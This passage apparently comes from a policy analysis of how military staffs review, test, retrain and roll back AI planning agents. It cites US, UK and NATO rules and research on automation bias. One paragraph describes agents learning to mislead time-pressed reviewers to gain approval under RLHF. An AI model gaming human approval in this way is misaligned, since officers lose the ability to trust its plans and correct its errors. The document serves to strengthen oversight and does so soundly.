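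Planting too many faults makes the reviewers look better than they are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Reviewers who meet a fault in every fourth plan will search harder than they would on ordinary days. If the team plants faults in only 2 percent of plans, it needs 1,000 plans to plant 20. At 20 minutes a plan, the officers would read for 333 hours, though most of that time would go to reviews they had to do anyway.

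The team also has to make sure no planted fault reaches a unit. Someone outside the review should keep a list of the altered plans, and software should block the release of any plan on it. Developers need the same list to keep the faults out of training data.

### How edits mislead

Live review also produces training material, because each edit pairs a draft with an officer's version. A plan that nobody edited should count as unlabelled unless an officer has recorded checking it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 live plans are faulty and reviewers catch 35 of them. If developers treat every unedited plan as approved, the other 15 enter the training set as good examples. They are only 1.5 percent of the plans, but they contain the faults that officers tend to miss, so training on them teaches the agent to repeat those faults.

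If developers reward an agent whenever a plan passes without edits, the agent may learn to win reviewers' approval rather than to plan well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that after models were trained on a reward based on human approval, people with limited time accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points in question answering and 18 in programming. Staff officers have more expertise than those reviewers, but they may also have less time per page.

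Edits for style cause a different problem. If 70 of 100 edits only change wording, the agent may learn a colonel's preferred phrasing before it learns more important corrections, such as waiting for the minesweepers. Software can separate out many of the style edits by checking whether a unit, place, time or quantity has changed. An officer still has to review the rest, because changing one word can change a task. In US Army doctrine, for example, to "seize" a port means to take it by force, while to "secure" it means to protect it.

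Some edits are right only for the circumstances in which they were made. An officer may delay a convoy because a minesweeper has broken down, and an agent that learns the delay without the reason will delay later convoys unnecessarily.

Reviewers can also pick up the agent's habits. An officer who has read its drafts for a year may come to see its usual opening move, such as flying in a light battalion before any ship sails, as normal. If a new version proposes a sound plan without that step, the officer may put it back, and the old agent's habit then enters the training data as an expert correction. The team can check for this by having reviewers and officers who have never used the agent plan the same mission. If the reviewers' own plans are much closer to the agent's than the other officers' plans are, the reviewers' approval has become weaker evidence that the agent's plans are good.

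### From an edit to a new version

A team can filter edits and control updates with the following procedure:

1. The planning software saves the draft, the final plan and the officer's reason, along with the information available at the time.
2. An officer marks each edit as a factual correction, a broken rule, a judgement about risk, a change of style or a response to that day's circumstances. Only the first three normally go further.
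3. A second expert, who does not know who made the edit, confirms or disputes it. Risk judgements keep the commander's limit as a condition.
4. Developers decide where the correction belongs, since a rule checker or a sentence of instructions may be enough.
5. If it belongs in training, they retrain a copy while the approved version stays in service.
6. They test the copy on the corrected case, on variations of it, on a fixed set of routine missions and on new scenarios.
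7. The commander approves the copy for a limited task, and officers check its plans more closely for a set period.
8. If it meets a failure condition set in advance, the team restores the previous version.

A new version of the agent can score higher overall yet fail on missions the old version handled. Suppose the old version produces viable plans for 190 of 200 test missions and the new one for 192. The new version may have fixed eight failures and introduced six. Officers should read all six, because they have learned to trust the agent on those missions. A split of eight to six could also easily arise by chance, so the team cannot claim an improvement.

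To revert to an earlier version, the team needs the old weights and the instructions, document library, rule checker and simulator connections that the tests covered. It should also rehearse the change. Reverting may be impossible if a vendor has withdrawn the old model or if the department has removed it from its networks, as the department planned to do with Anthropic's. Officers must also recheck plans the faulty version wrote that units have not yet carried out.

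US Army Cyber Command uses AI agents to defend and attack computer networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that people check the agents' work every day, retrain them when necessary and widen their independence in steps, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs* adds that each agent needs a job qualification before its first mission, and that agents that make errors get more training and then return to duty. Neither article mentions repeating the qualification after retraining, although retraining could introduce a new fault. Network tasks recur every day, so an error may show up within hours, while a campaign planner's error may take weeks to appear.

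### Losing the ability to plan

Officers who only review plans may gradually lose the skill that makes their reviews useful. The best recent measurement comes from medicine, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. It is also unclear whether planning skill fades in the same way as a visual skill.

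The War on the Rocks article on headquarters staffs warns that a staff used to AI may be unable to plan when the network fails or the data goes bad. It recommends cutting mainly the jobs that produce information and keeping the people experienced enough to challenge the software. But many officers get that experience by doing the routine jobs. A headquarters could reserve some missions for junior officers to plan by hand and hold regular exercises with the agent switched off. If judges scoring blind find that plans from those exercises are getting worse, the commander knows the staff is losing a skill it needs both in an outage and in ordinary reviews. Plans made without the agent also give developers examples it has not influenced.

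### What the rules require

US rules for autonomous weapons apply only partly to planning software. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

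An agent that schedules ships to Varra is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it. If an agent recommends targets and an officer enters them into a guided weapon, the directive covers the weapon, but it is much less clear whether it covers the recommendation. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who led the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive does not cover science and technology work, which includes laboratory tests and field experiments. An early research prototype of a planner would therefore fall outside the directive, both because it is not a weapon system and because it is still at the science and technology stage.

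In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a Senate hearing that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing new threats and lessons from the war with Iran. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the department to issue an update within 90 days and to review the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have been made public by December 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had asked how the new version would guard against risks from targeting recommendations made by decision-support software. How the department responds could determine whether the directive covers any planning tools.

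The memorandum applies more widely than the directive. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, describes limits on disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems, and tests of their security and reliability. These provisions could affect how a vendor updates a planning agent, but they do not replace a staff's own tests of the agent's plans.

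The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 is mainly a programme for adopting AI quickly. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including agents for battle management. A related order requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, but this requirement does not cover how an officer should check a plan.

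In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would add firmer duties for autonomous weapons and military AI. It would require means for operators to supervise relevant systems and intervene, records of target selection data and logic, and a repository of failures and near misses. A similar repository for planning errors would let one headquarters learn from another's mistakes. The bill was still pending when Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) appeared in mid-November. Jack Reed, whose proposal the committee text largely follows, is in line to chair the committee in January 2027 after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

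British policy applies more directly to planning agents. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024, covers AI across UK defence, not only in weapons. It turns the ministry's ethical principles into duties that last for a system's whole life, including risk assessment and testing. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for these duties. The publication does not set how many minutes an officer needs per plan or what detection rate is good enough, so a planning staff has to work these out.

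NATO has principles but no detailed rule on reviewing plans. Its 2021 AI strategy commits allies to lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. It also calls for testing within defined uses throughout a system's life, which would include retesting after an update. NATO kept these principles when it revised the strategy in 2024, but it relies largely on its members to apply them.

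### Agent Network, approval and speed

The Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project for live operations, in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European Commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department says the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will also recommend courses of action.

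The department promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but no results appear to be public as of December 2026. Its description does not specify how many options the software discards before a commander sees any, who checks the ranking, or how long a reviewer has.

Witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that the existence of an approval button does not prove that a person is in control. The experiments on automation bias support her, since participants often failed to reject wrong advice even though they were free to do so. But the hearing was about targeting, and the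 witness list in the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes nobody from the Pentagon or its suppliers, so the testimony does not establish how well current military reviews work.

The time available for review depends on how a headquarters organises the work. The War on the Rocks article on targeting calculates about 86 seconds per decision from a widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours in the war with Iran. That would be the limit if one team handled the strikes one after another. Ten teams working in parallel would have over 14 minutes per decision, and officers can do some checks in advance. But more teams need more experts, and the teams still have to notice when two separately approved strikes or plans conflict.

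A slow review can cost lives when the enemy moves first, and the best plan for Varra is useless if the staff approves it on day 3. Tadross and Jonker of Scale AI argue that the United States may not have even two days to plan in a war with China. They want people to move from approving each step to supervising the process. That is reasonable for tasks that officers can check quickly and reverse, such as a first draft of a loading table. It is harder to justify for an order that sends ships into a strait, because officers cannot undo it afterwards.

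Faster drafting can also give officers more time to check plans. Suppose a staff has 48 hours before the convoy must sail and normally spends 40 writing the plan, which leaves eight for review. If an agent produces the drafts in one hour, the staff has 47 hours to question the assumptions, look at the plans the ranking discarded and call the minesweepers. The commander has to reserve that time before the operation starts, or the next headquarters up may set an earlier deadline.
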